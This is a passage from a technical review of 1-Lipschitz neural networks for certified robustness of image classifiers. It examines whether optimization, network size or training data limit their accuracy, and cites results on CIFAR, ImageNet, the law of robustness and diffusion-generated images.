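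Initialization seems to matter more than speed. CPL, SLL and SOC all contain a shortcut, and AOL and LOT can start as the identity. BCOP and Cayley, which have neither property, were among the weakest. Prach and colleagues suggest that the reason is MaxMin, which folds the input space and can bring different images closer together. If the layers between activations start as the identity, only the first fold has any effect, because MaxMin doesn't change pairs already in order. If they start as random rotations, every activation folds the space again. The pattern isn't perfect, since SLL has a shortcut but did worse than AOL on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

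Some runs failed outright. One BCOP network scored 9.8% on Imagenette, no better than random guessing among the ten classes. A small CPL network ran into numerical errors on CIFAR-100, and the largest LOT network didn't fit in 80 GB of memory.

### Why plain networks stall with depth

The SOC network with MaxMin described earlier fell from 76.9% to 71.6% clean accuracy when its depth grew from 20 to 40 layers. Adding layers to a MaxMin network should never make it fit the training data worse, because the extra convolutions can be the identity, and the extra activations then do nothing. The network's gradients cannot have vanished, since they keep their length at any depth.

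Hu, Zou and colleagues plotted certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 against depth, using the best published results for BCOP, SOC and Cayley networks. Accuracy declined beyond a certain depth for all three, while their own LiResNet kept improving. Because the training recipes differed, they also ran a comparison with GloRo training, changing only the type of block. The table shows clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

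| Blocks | Plain convolution | Ordinary residual block | LiResNet block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74.7 / 62.6 | 72.6 / 60.0 | 76.5 / 63.7 |
| 12 | 65.5 / 55.0 | 72.5 / 59.8 | 77.0 / 64.2 |
| 18 | did not converge | 72.4 / 59.9 | 77.2 / 64.5 |

Optimization clearly fails in the plain network, which loses nine points of clean accuracy when its depth doubles and cannot be trained at 18 blocks. An ordinary shortcut makes the deep network trainable, but the network with the shortcut starts from a lower accuracy and does not become more accurate with depth.

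Hu, Zou and colleagues attribute this to the loose bound for ordinary shortcuts, which adds 1 to the branch's Lipschitz constant. The bound is exact only if the branch can push an input further in the direction it already points, and two directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. For example, if a branch turns every input by 90° and halves its length, adding the input back stretches it by √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, but the bound is 1.5. Over 18 such blocks, the true factor is 7.5 and the bound is 1,478. GloRo's loss depends on the bound, so training has to suppress the branches even when the actual stretching is much smaller.

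A LiResNet block is a single convolution, so power iteration would give 1.12 in this example. The product over many blocks can still be a loose bound, but the shortcut no longer makes it looser.

Solving the depth problem raised accuracy only slightly. Going from 6 to 36 blocks improved LiResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.5% to 77.7% and its certified accuracy from 63.7% to 64.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy stayed between 27.1% and 27.3% at every depth. The stall was also not inherent to orthogonal layers. When Lai and colleagues later put Cayley and SOC layers into LiResNet's layout, both came within one percentage point of its clean accuracy.

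### The cost of each update

Most methods convert free weights into constrained ones inside the network. Brau and colleagues point out that training must run this conversion for every layer on each forward pass and differentiate through it on each backward pass. For AOL, BCOP, Cayley, LOT and SLL, the work grows with the cube of the number of channels, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight, compared with four for SOC, CPL and an ordinary convolution.

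Better code and larger batches have removed much of this overhead. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* reports that AOC causes a 10% slowdown in a realistic ImageNet setup. In the paper's ResNet-34 timings, AOC slowed the network by 13%, while the original BCOP code slowed it by 103%.

The faster code let Boissin and colleagues enlarge the 2019 BCOP network from 2.6 million to 41.3 million parameters. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 58.2% to 64.3%, but clean accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 74.0%. Slow layers also cannot explain the 26-point difference in clean accuracy between their two ImageNet networks, because both networks use the same kind of layer.

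LipNeXt avoids the conversion by updating orthogonal matrices directly. Partly because it uses 16-bit arithmetic, its billion-parameter model takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while the much smaller BRONet takes 10.5.

The direct updates are approximate. Hu and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on their two stabilizing techniques, the correction after each epoch and Lookahead. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy in percent.

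| LipNeXt, 256M parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both techniques | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 |
| No periodic correction | 84.8 / 72.3 | 57.2 / 43.3 |
| No Lookahead | 84.4 / 72.4 | 57.4 / 43.5 |

Removing either one lowers accuracy by less than a point in every case. The periodic correction matters more for the certificate than for accuracy, since matrices that have drifted from orthogonality may stretch distances slightly. LipNeXt probably benefits from its optimizer mainly indirectly, because the updates take little compute and so make it practical to train much larger networks.

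### Training for longer

Even if each update takes little computation, 1-Lipschitz networks may need far more updates. Prach and Lampert trained three kinds of model on the same CIFAR-10 data for increasing numbers of epochs. Clean and certified accuracy both improved, but each doubling of the training time added less than the one before. They also found that, with total computation held fixed, each doubling of the number of training images added about five points of certified accuracy.

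After 3,000 epochs, a network with CPL layers certified 93% of the training images but only 62% of the test images. Prach and Lampert then trained without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. They also raised the offset in the loss to √2, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. With these changes, a fully connected AOL network certified almost every training image at that radius. Training can therefore find 1-Lipschitz networks that fit the CIFAR-10 training images with very large margins.

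This differs from Prach and Lampert's paper on N-activations a year earlier, which described fitting the training data as generally harder than generalizing. Training length may explain the difference. Fitting the data robustly took a very large number of epochs, so a network trained for fewer can look unable to fit it.

They also trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two versions of the same loss, which divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, the overall size of the scores doesn't affect the loss, and the network reached 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy. With t = 1/10, small scores raise the loss, so the network has to produce larger margins, and it reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. Both runs used the same layers and initialization, which did not prevent the first from reaching 93.2%, so a general failure to train cannot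 explain the 16-point drop in clean accuracy.

Prach and Lampert found that initializing near the identity favours certified accuracy, while high clean accuracy requires random initialization. Together with batch normalization, the choice of initialization accounted for most of the architectural trade-off between the two, especially in short training runs.

### How much can optimization explain?

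On CIFAR-10, the CPL network trained for 3,000 epochs fails to certify 38% of the test images but only 7% of the training images, so failure to fit the training data accounts for at most roughly a fifth of the shortfall in certified test accuracy. The share is probably smaller, because fitting the last few training images doesn't necessarily help with new ones. Choosing a better layer or a deeper LiResNet raised clean accuracy by about one to three points in these experiments, but LipNeXt is still about ten points behind an ordinary wide residual network.

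This estimate includes only failures to fit the training images. Many different networks can fit the same images, and none of these experiments rules out that a better optimizer could find one that generalizes better, as happens with ordinary networks.

The case is also weaker on ImageNet. The fitting experiments used CIFAR-10, which has far fewer training images and classes. LipNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet was still rising at two billion parameters, so networks may still be underfitting ImageNet, either because they are too small or train for too few epochs.

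## Are the networks too small?

A 1-Lipschitz network could have too few parameters to label the training images correctly, to do so with a margin, or to represent a classifier that is also robust on new images. Researchers can test the first two possibilities by training a network and counting how many training images it gets right, with and without the margin. The third is harder to test because nobody knows what the best robust classifier looks like. The evidence comes from enlarging networks and from theorems about how many parameters a smooth function needs.

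### Memorizing random labels

Béthune and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-100 training images with random ones. This leaves no pattern to learn, so a network can fit the labels only by memorizing all 50,000 images. Their 1-Lipschitz network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units with MaxMin activations, followed by an output layer. It had about 4.3 million weights and no convolutions. After 250 passes through the data without augmentation, it reached 99.96% training accuracy.

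The same architecture was trained once using cross-entropy with the scores multiplied by 256, and once using a loss that rewarded a larger average margin and heavily penalized margins below 36/255.

| Loss | Training accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| Margin loss | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

Test accuracy was 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes. Since both networks are the same size, the difference in certified accuracy comes from the loss.

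A 1-Lipschitz network can certify random labels on CIFAR because the images are far enough apart. Colour values in CIFAR have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated images are typically √(2 × 3,072) × 0.25, or about 20, apart. A decision boundary halfway between them is about 10 from each image, far more than the certification radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, so even much closer pairs are far enough apart.

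Networks can also fit the true labels with a large margin. The fully connected AOL network from the previous section, which certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at radius 1, has eight layers and roughly 70 million weights. Prach and Lampert also trained a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network on images reduced to 16 principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. Without augmentation, the network still certified 97% of the training images at radius 36/255. These components contain little information about the classes of new images, since an ordinary network trained on them reached only 43% test accuracy.

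The radius-1 network also did much worse on test images than on training images, at every radius. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck on CIFAR-10. They add that fitting 50,000 images doesn't show that a network could represent a robust classifier for all images of this kind. They expect larger networks to help once there is far more training data. In their runs with up to a million generated images, the gains from more data eventually shrank when network size was fixed.

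### Larger networks on small datasets

Hu and colleagues trained two LipNeXt models without generated data, one with 64 million parameters and one with 256 million. The table shows how many percentage points the larger model gained or lost relative to the smaller one.

| Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
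| Tiny-ImageNet | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +2.8 |

If the smaller model lacked the capacity to produce large margins, the larger model should improve results most at the largest radii. On both CIFAR datasets it improved them least there, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than the smaller one. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger model was better at every radius.

When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further on CIFAR, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. They countered it by adding generated images to the training data.

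### Larger networks on ImageNet

The results are different on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on the 400-class subset to save computation, and trained for radius 1. They first varied the width (the number of channels) in networks with 32 layers.

| Width | Parameters | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 128M | 43.5% | 24.5% |
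| 2,048 | 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each row has about twice as many parameters as the one before. Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy and 2.3 to 3.2 points of clean accuracy, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking.

They then fixed the width at 2,048 and varied the depth.

| Layers | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
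|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

The clean accuracy printed for the 8-layer network is probably a misprint, perhaps for 40.7%. It implies that 73% of the network's correct predictions are certified, compared with 56% to 58% in every other run.

Depth appears to help less than width. Going from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points of certified accuracy, while the same fourfold increase in parameters through width added 3.8. But the 128-layer result is uncertain, because Hu and colleagues report higher accuracy for a network of the same depth and width in a separate comparison of five billion-parameter networks. That network reached 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy, both over two points higher than in the table. If those figures are right, accuracy was still rising at 128 layers. Among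 the five networks, the one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 did best, but the worst was only 1.4 points behind in certified accuracy.

Network size seems to help less on the full dataset, where increasing the parameters from one to two billion raised clean and certified accuracy by only about one percentage point at either training radius.

If LipNeXt's clean accuracy kept rising by about one point with each doubling of parameters, closing the 19-point gap to ResNet-50 would take about 17 doublings, or roughly 300 trillion parameters. A larger LipNeXt would probably be more accurate, but a shortage of parameters alone cannot explain why LipNeXt trails ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, one-eightieth as many. Hu and colleagues report only test accuracy, so it is unclear whether the larger models fit the training images better or generalize better from them.

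### The law of robustness

A theorem known as the universal law of robustness suggests that robust networks need far more parameters than ordinary ones. Bubeck and Sellke proved it in 2021, and Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, restates it with explicit constants. It concerns functions that fit n training examples with d input values each, and it makes three assumptions:

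- The labels, which lie between −1 and 1, contain noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label when the input is known.
- The function comes from a class with p adjustable parameters. The parameters are not extremely large, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of them. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that it differs from its average by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution.

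Suppose a function's mean squared error on the training examples is lower than σ² by ε. It must then have fitted some of the noise. According to the law, with high probability every such function in the class satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ ε √(nd/p).

The argument has three steps:

1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by only about L/√d at a typical input.
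2. To fit the noise, these small differences must line up with n random noise terms. For a function chosen in advance, the probability of this is about exp(−ε²nd/L²).
3. A class with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to line up with the noise only if p is at least ε²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Fitting the noise at all takes about n parameters. Doing so with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about d times as many.

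According to the law, enough parameters are necessary for robustness but do not guarantee it. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One kind achieves the smoothness that the law allows once p reaches about nd, while the other is not robust at any size.

### What the law implies for image datasets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 values each (d), so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images with 150,528 values each at the usual resolution, so its nd is about 1.9 × 10¹¹. That is roughly 90 times the parameter count of the largest LipNeXt, which has about 2 × 10⁹ parameters. On CIFAR-10, the parameter count of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt exceeds nd, or comes close to it if we count only the degrees of freedom in its orthogonal matrices. This network is still ten points less accurate than an ordinary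 wide residual network.

The ImageNet figure assumes a much larger radius than these networks aim for, so it does not show that LipNeXt is far too small. The law scales distances so that a typical input is about 1 away from the average input. With a standard deviation of 0.25 per colour value, a typical CIFAR image is about 14 from the average image. In a two-class problem with target scores of −1 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the law's units would therefore certify a radius of about 14, a hundred times the usual 36/255.

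A smaller radius allows a larger Lipschitz constant, and the required number of parameters is inversely proportional to the square of that constant. At radius 36/255, the constant can be about 100, so CIFAR-10 requires about 16,000 parameters instead of 150 million. That is fewer than the number of images, so robustness at this radius requires no more parameters than ordinary fitting. At radius 1, the same calculation gives about 800,000 parameters for CIFAR-10. If ImageNet's colour values have a similar spread, it requires about 20 million, a hundredth of the number in the largest LipNeXt.

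This explains how a network with 4.3 million weights could fit random labels and certify 91% of them, although nd is 36 times larger. The estimates also leave out constants. Peter's version of the bound on L includes a factor of 1/512, which lowers the proven requirement by a further factor of about 260,000.

Images also violate the assumption of isoperimetry across all d dimensions, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. In Prach and Lampert's analysis of CIFAR-10, 16 of the 3,072 principal components account for 72% of the variance, so at least one of them accounts for 4.5% or more. If the images followed a Gaussian distribution with these variances, smooth functions could vary at least as much on them as on data spread evenly over 22 dimensions.

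Prach and Lampert estimated the effective dimension differently, from how the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. In d\* dimensions, this distance is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d\*), and their measurements gave a d\* of about 28. Using 28 instead of 3,072 in the law reduces nd for CIFAR-10 to 1.4 million.

Two other papers weaken the assumption of isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Their bound is L ≥ ε√(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough to fit some distributions robustly. They note that this is consistent with practice, where networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

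Peter's paper covers distributions in which large deviations are more common than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds for them if p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. LipNeXt has over a thousand parameters per training image, so it doesn't meet this condition. A weaker bound applies instead, and under it a Lipschitz constant near 1 requires only about n√d parameters.

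The table compares these requirements for a Lipschitz constant near 1 in the law's units, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about the inputs | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry in all d dimensions | nd | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Peter's weaker condition | n√d | 2.8 × 10⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁸ |
| Isoperimetry in 28 dimensions | 28n | 1.4 × 10⁶ | no estimate |
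| Inputs within a ball | n | 5.0 × 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁶ |

Only the requirement in the first row exceeds the size of the largest LipNeXt. In the other rows, the theorem doesn't rule out that a network of that size could be robust, but it doesn't show that it would be.

Wu and colleagues also proved that L ≥ εn^(1/d), again up to a constant, for any number of parameters. The bound matters only when the number of examples is exponential in the dimension. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound has no practical effect.

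The law also applies only to functions that fit noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. A network that learned the real pattern without fitting the wrong labels could be smooth with fewer parameters than the law requires.

### Extending the law to classifiers

The original law bounds the Lipschitz constant of a function with numerical outputs. For a classifier, this constant means little by itself, since rescaling the scores changes it but not the predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which it calls class stability.

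Their theorem covers two-class problems in which every classifier in the class makes errors on at least a share ε of all inputs, for example because of label noise. If a classifier's training error is at least ε below the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves on all inputs, it has fitted noise. With p ≥ n and isoperimetric inputs, its class stability S then satisfies, up to constants,

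S < (1/ε) √(p/(nd)),

unless S is already as small as about 1/√d. Keeping S near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, as in the original law.

von Berg and colleagues conclude that a classifier with only about n parameters must be unstable if it fits the data. But the scale matters here too. With p = n, the bound allows an average distance of about 1/√d, which for CIFAR-10 is 14/√3,072, or 0.25 in ordinary pixel units. This is more than 36/255, so a classifier that is unstable in this sense could still be robust at the usual radius. They also suggest that d may stand for the dimension of the curved surface near which the images lie, rather than the number of pixel values.

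This first theorem applies to a finite class of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. A second version covers networks with continuously adjustable weights. It replaces the distance to the boundary with the size of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant, averaged over inputs. For a two-class network with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, this is the average certified radius, so the second version applies directly to the networks in this report.

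The experiments tested the prediction on ordinary networks with no Lipschitz constraint, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training images. Attacks of increasing size were used to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off, in both fully connected and convolutional networks. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a wide network that fits its training images and has a relatively distant boundary can still classify new images poorly.

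The effect of width also depended on the data. On synthetic Gaussian data with small variance, class stability rose with width and then levelled off, as before, but with larger variance it eventually fell as the networks widened.

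## Is training data the bottleneck?

1-Lipschitz networks can certify nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images but far fewer of its test images, which usually means a network has too little training data. Adding generated images raises BRONet's clean accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points on ImageNet, but BRONet remains well behind unconstrained networks, and the gains from generated images level off early. Certified accuracies in this section are for radius 36/255 unless stated otherwise.

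### A problem that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

Prach and Lampert constructed a two-class problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfect robust classifier exists, but learning a robust one takes an enormous number of examples. Each input is a list of d numbers:

1. The first d − 1 numbers are each 1 or −1, chosen at random.
2. A rule φ gives every combination of these numbers a label, 1 or −1. The rule is drawn at random from all possible rules, so knowing the labels of some combinations doesn't help to predict the others.
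3. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny constant δ.

A classifier that outputs the sign of the last number is always correct. A robust classifier can instead round each of the first d − 1 numbers to 1 or −1 and look up the label in φ, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can change its prediction.

However, the learner doesn't know φ. An attacker can set the last number to zero by moving the input by only δ, which leaves the learner with just the large numbers. If their combination did not appear in the training set, any prediction is right half the time, averaged over all possible rules.

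Prach and Lampert set d to ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 for n training examples. With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, there are 22 large numbers, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, so robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average. Reaching 99% would take about 16 million examples, and each additional large number would double the number of examples needed.

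Clean accuracy can also suffer. A 1-Lipschitz network can classify every input correctly by basing its prediction on the last number, but its certified radius is then at most δ. If the loss requires larger margins, the network has to use the large numbers. On new combinations of them, their incorrect contribution to the output can outweigh the correct but tiny contribution of the last number.

The theorem shows that robust learning can be impractical even when a robust classifier exists and ordinary learning is easy. It does not establish this for photographs, because photographs of cats have a lot in common, whereas the rule φ has no pattern. Prach and Lampert also proved an upper bound on the number of examples needed when inputs lie between 0 and 1 and perturbations may change every value. For CIFAR-sized images, the bound is about 10⁹²⁶ examples even if a robust classifier tolerates changes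 of ½ in every value. Existing networks certify over 60% of the test images after training on 50,000, so real images must be far easier than the worst case.

The construction also doesn't distinguish a shortage of data from a shortage of capacity. Most rules φ have no description shorter than the full table of 4.2 million labels, so a network would need a very large number of parameters to store such a rule.

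### Small but useful features in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 has features like the tiny last number. They kept only some of the images' 3,072 principal components, converted the result back into images, and trained an ordinary convolutional network and a 1-Lipschitz network with CPL layers on these images.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz, certified training images | 1-Lipschitz, certified test images |
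|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone classifies 85% of the test images correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies 9%, about the same as guessing.

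The reason is that these components are small. A typical CIFAR image is at a distance of about 14 from the average image, so 2% of the variance corresponds to a distance of about 2. Spread over 2,560 directions, this is about 0.04 per direction. A perturbation of 36/255, or 0.14, is more than three times as large, so an attacker can overwrite the image's value in any one of these directions. An ordinary network can still use a difference of 0.04 by multiplying it by a hundred. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge it, so the difference changes the margin by at most 0.06, while certification requires a margin of 0.20.

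Combining many directions could give a larger margin, since the total distance is about 2, but the trained network didn't achieve one even on its training images. The last 1,024 components hold only 0.02% of the variance, so two typical images differ by about 0.28 in these directions. Two images of different classes must be at least that far apart for both to have a certified radius of 36/255, so even combining all of these directions could barely give the required margin. An ordinary network still reached 39% test accuracy on these components.

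However, losing the small components doesn't directly explain much of the accuracy gap. Without them, the ordinary network still reaches 91%, only three points lower than with them. It may also rely on faint patterns within the first 512 components, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

The fourth row of the table most closely resembles the theorem. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies 65% of the training images but only 35% of the test images, while the ordinary network reaches 86% test accuracy. But Prach and Lampert produced this result by removing components 17 to 512, which contain many useful features that are large enough for a robust network. Adding those components to the first 16 raises certified test accuracy from 31% to 61%.

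### Doubling the training set

Prach and Lampert also measured the effect of data directly by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. When they reduced the number of images, they increased the number of epochs by the same factor, so every run used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. Adding computation without adding images helped much less.

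They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. On CIFAR-100, accuracy hardly rose at first because the smallest training sets gave results close to guessing. On MNIST, accuracy leveled off as it approached 100%. Between these extremes, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images.

They offer two possible reasons for the logarithm. If a prediction depends on only a few of the closest training images, the chance that the nth image is among them is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows roughly in proportion to ln n. The other possible reason is that the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks slowly as the training set grows. Since CIFAR-10 behaves as if it had about 28 dimensions, doubling the training set shortens this distance by about 2.4%, and halving the distance would take 2²⁸, or about 270 million,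 times as many images.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ images for a test image to have a neighbour within a distance of about 1. Neural networks need far fewer because they learn patterns that apply beyond the nearest image. If the gain of five points per doubling of the training data continued, certified accuracy would rise from 62% to 90% with about 2.4 million real images. The gain would probably shrink before then, as it did on MNIST.

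The architecture of 1-Lipschitz networks may also increase their need for data. Ordinary networks benefit greatly from convolutions, which build in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in the image. But with enough training, fully connected and convolutional 1-Lipschitz networks performed about equally well. If 1-Lipschitz networks benefit less from convolutions, they have to learn more from examples.

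### What generated images add

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use diffusion models to generate more. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images that resemble its training set. If it is also trained on the class labels, it can generate images of a chosen class, so each image has a label. The table shows percent accuracy without and with generated images.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
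|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 81.6 → 87.2 | 70.6 → 78.3 | 42.5 → 54.5 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-100 | 54.3 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 49.1 | 20.3 → 27.2 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 49.3 → 52.3 | 37.6 → 40.7 | 19.6 → 21.6 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | CIFAR-10 | 85.0 → 88.2 | 73.2 → 79.2 | 43.3 → 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | CIFAR-100 | 57.4 → 62.1 | 44.1 → 51.2 | 22.2 → 27.5 |

The BRONet results come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, and the LipNeXt results from Hu and colleagues. On both CIFAR datasets, training with generated images raises BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 more than its clean accuracy. At radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises by twelve points, so the generated images also increase its margins.

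Training on generated images closes about 41% of the clean-accuracy gap between BRONet and the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and 30% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it closes 11% of the gap between BRONet and ResNet-50. The two ordinary networks were trained without generated images, but such images might not have helped them much. Hu, Leino and colleagues cite work by Azizi and colleagues in which adding too many generated images lowered an ordinary network's accuracy.

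The smaller gain on ImageNet doesn't prove that data matters less there. BRONet's training used four million generated images for CIFAR-10, 80 times the number of real ones, but only two million for ImageNet, about 1.6 times the real number.

Generated images also reduce the advantage of a larger network. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has nearly four times as many parameters as BRONet, and its lead in clean accuracy falls from 3.4 points to 1.0 when both use generated data.

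### When more images stop helping

In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained networks with LOT layers and several sizes of LiResNet on CIFAR-10, and varied the number of generated images from 50,000 to 10 million. Each epoch contained 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images, so computation per epoch stayed the same.

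The table shows their 40-layer LOT network after 600 epochs.

| Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 64.4% |
| 1 million | 81.2% | 68.9% |
| 5 million | 81.4% | 69.1% |
| 10 million | 81.2% | 69.0% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first million generated images. Training was long enough to use the rest, since 600 epochs with 35,000 generated images each amount to 21 million image presentations. Model size made little difference to this plateau.

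Adding a million generated images raised the LOT network's certified accuracy by 4.5 points, much less than Prach and Lampert's trend would suggest for a million real images. The additional images enlarge the training set 21-fold, or by more than four doublings, and a gain of five points per doubling would add about 22 points. Prach and Lampert also saw shrinking gains in their own runs with generated images, and they suggest that fixed network size and lower image quality may both contribute.

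Other choices can give larger gains. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, raised the certified accuracy of an enlarged LiResNet from 69.2% to 78.1% with generated images. They used three generated images for every real one and removed the 20% whose labels seemed least reliable. This 8.9-point gain is still less than two doublings of real data would add if the trend held.

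### New information or regularization?

The diffusion models for CIFAR-10 learned only from the same 50,000 training images. They therefore cannot add facts about cats or ships that those images don't contain, although a model's design does include assumptions about how images vary. Yet generated images can be more useful than the originals. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures and measured its certified accuracy:

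| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| One real to three generated | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The filter brought in some outside information, because the classifier that scored the generated images had been pretrained on 940 million other images. But with equal numbers of real and generated images, filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Altstidl and colleagues, who didn't filter their images, also found that training on generated images alone beat training on real ones alone.

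Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify. In their view, a 1-Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity to fit unusual images and images close to the decision boundary. Generated data makes such images a smaller share of the training set, which leaves more capacity to learn a robust boundary for the other images.

Altstidl and colleagues instead describe the extra data as a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting details that don't carry over to new images. They found that generated data helped most when it also greatly reduced the difference between training and test accuracy. Results from longer training also support this view. Going from 200 to 600 epochs barely changed the LOT network's certified accuracy without generated images (64.5% to 64.4%), but raised it from 67.5% to 69.1% with five million generated images.

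They also tested dropout, which regularizes a network by switching off random units during training. They used SortNet, a network built to resist perturbations that may change every colour value slightly. Without generated data, removing dropout lowered SortNet's certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated data, the best result was 41.8% without dropout and 41.3% with it. The generated images apparently replaced the regularization that dropout had provided.

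On CIFAR-10, regularization is the better supported explanation, since 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the real training images with large margins if they train long enough. It is also consistent with the growth of robust overfitting in larger LipNeXt models. But the two explanations could both be partly right, because a network that has to fit unusual images may learn details that don't generalize. Removing the hardest real images without adding any others would help to distinguish the two explanations. If Hu, Leino and colleagues are right, certified accuracy should rise even though the training set is smaller.

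Additional correct predictions also account for more of the gain in certified accuracy in some networks than in others. In an earlier version of their study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Altstidl and colleagues found that generated images hardly changed the distribution of the LOT network's certified radii. The share of correct predictions it could certify rose only from 84% to 85%, so nearly all of its gain came from classifying more images correctly. For BRONet, that share rose from 87% to 90%.

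### Is the need for data specific to 1-Lipschitz networks?

Other robust classifiers need a lot of data too. Prach and Lampert estimated the certified accuracy of randomized smoothing, which doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant of the underlying network. That accuracy kept improving as they added generated images, while the gains of their 1-Lipschitz networks shrank.

Adversarial training also benefits from very large amounts of generated data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fits formulas for how the adversarial training loss depends on factors such as the amount and quality of the data. The networks generally train on each generated CIFAR-10 image only once, so the formulas measure the value of adding a new image rather than repeating an old one.

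Brau and colleagues report that adversarial training reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. They give an estimate that closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and they doubt that researchers can keep adding data indefinitely. The estimate is for perturbations that may change every colour value, so it doesn't apply directly to the Euclidean radii used here.

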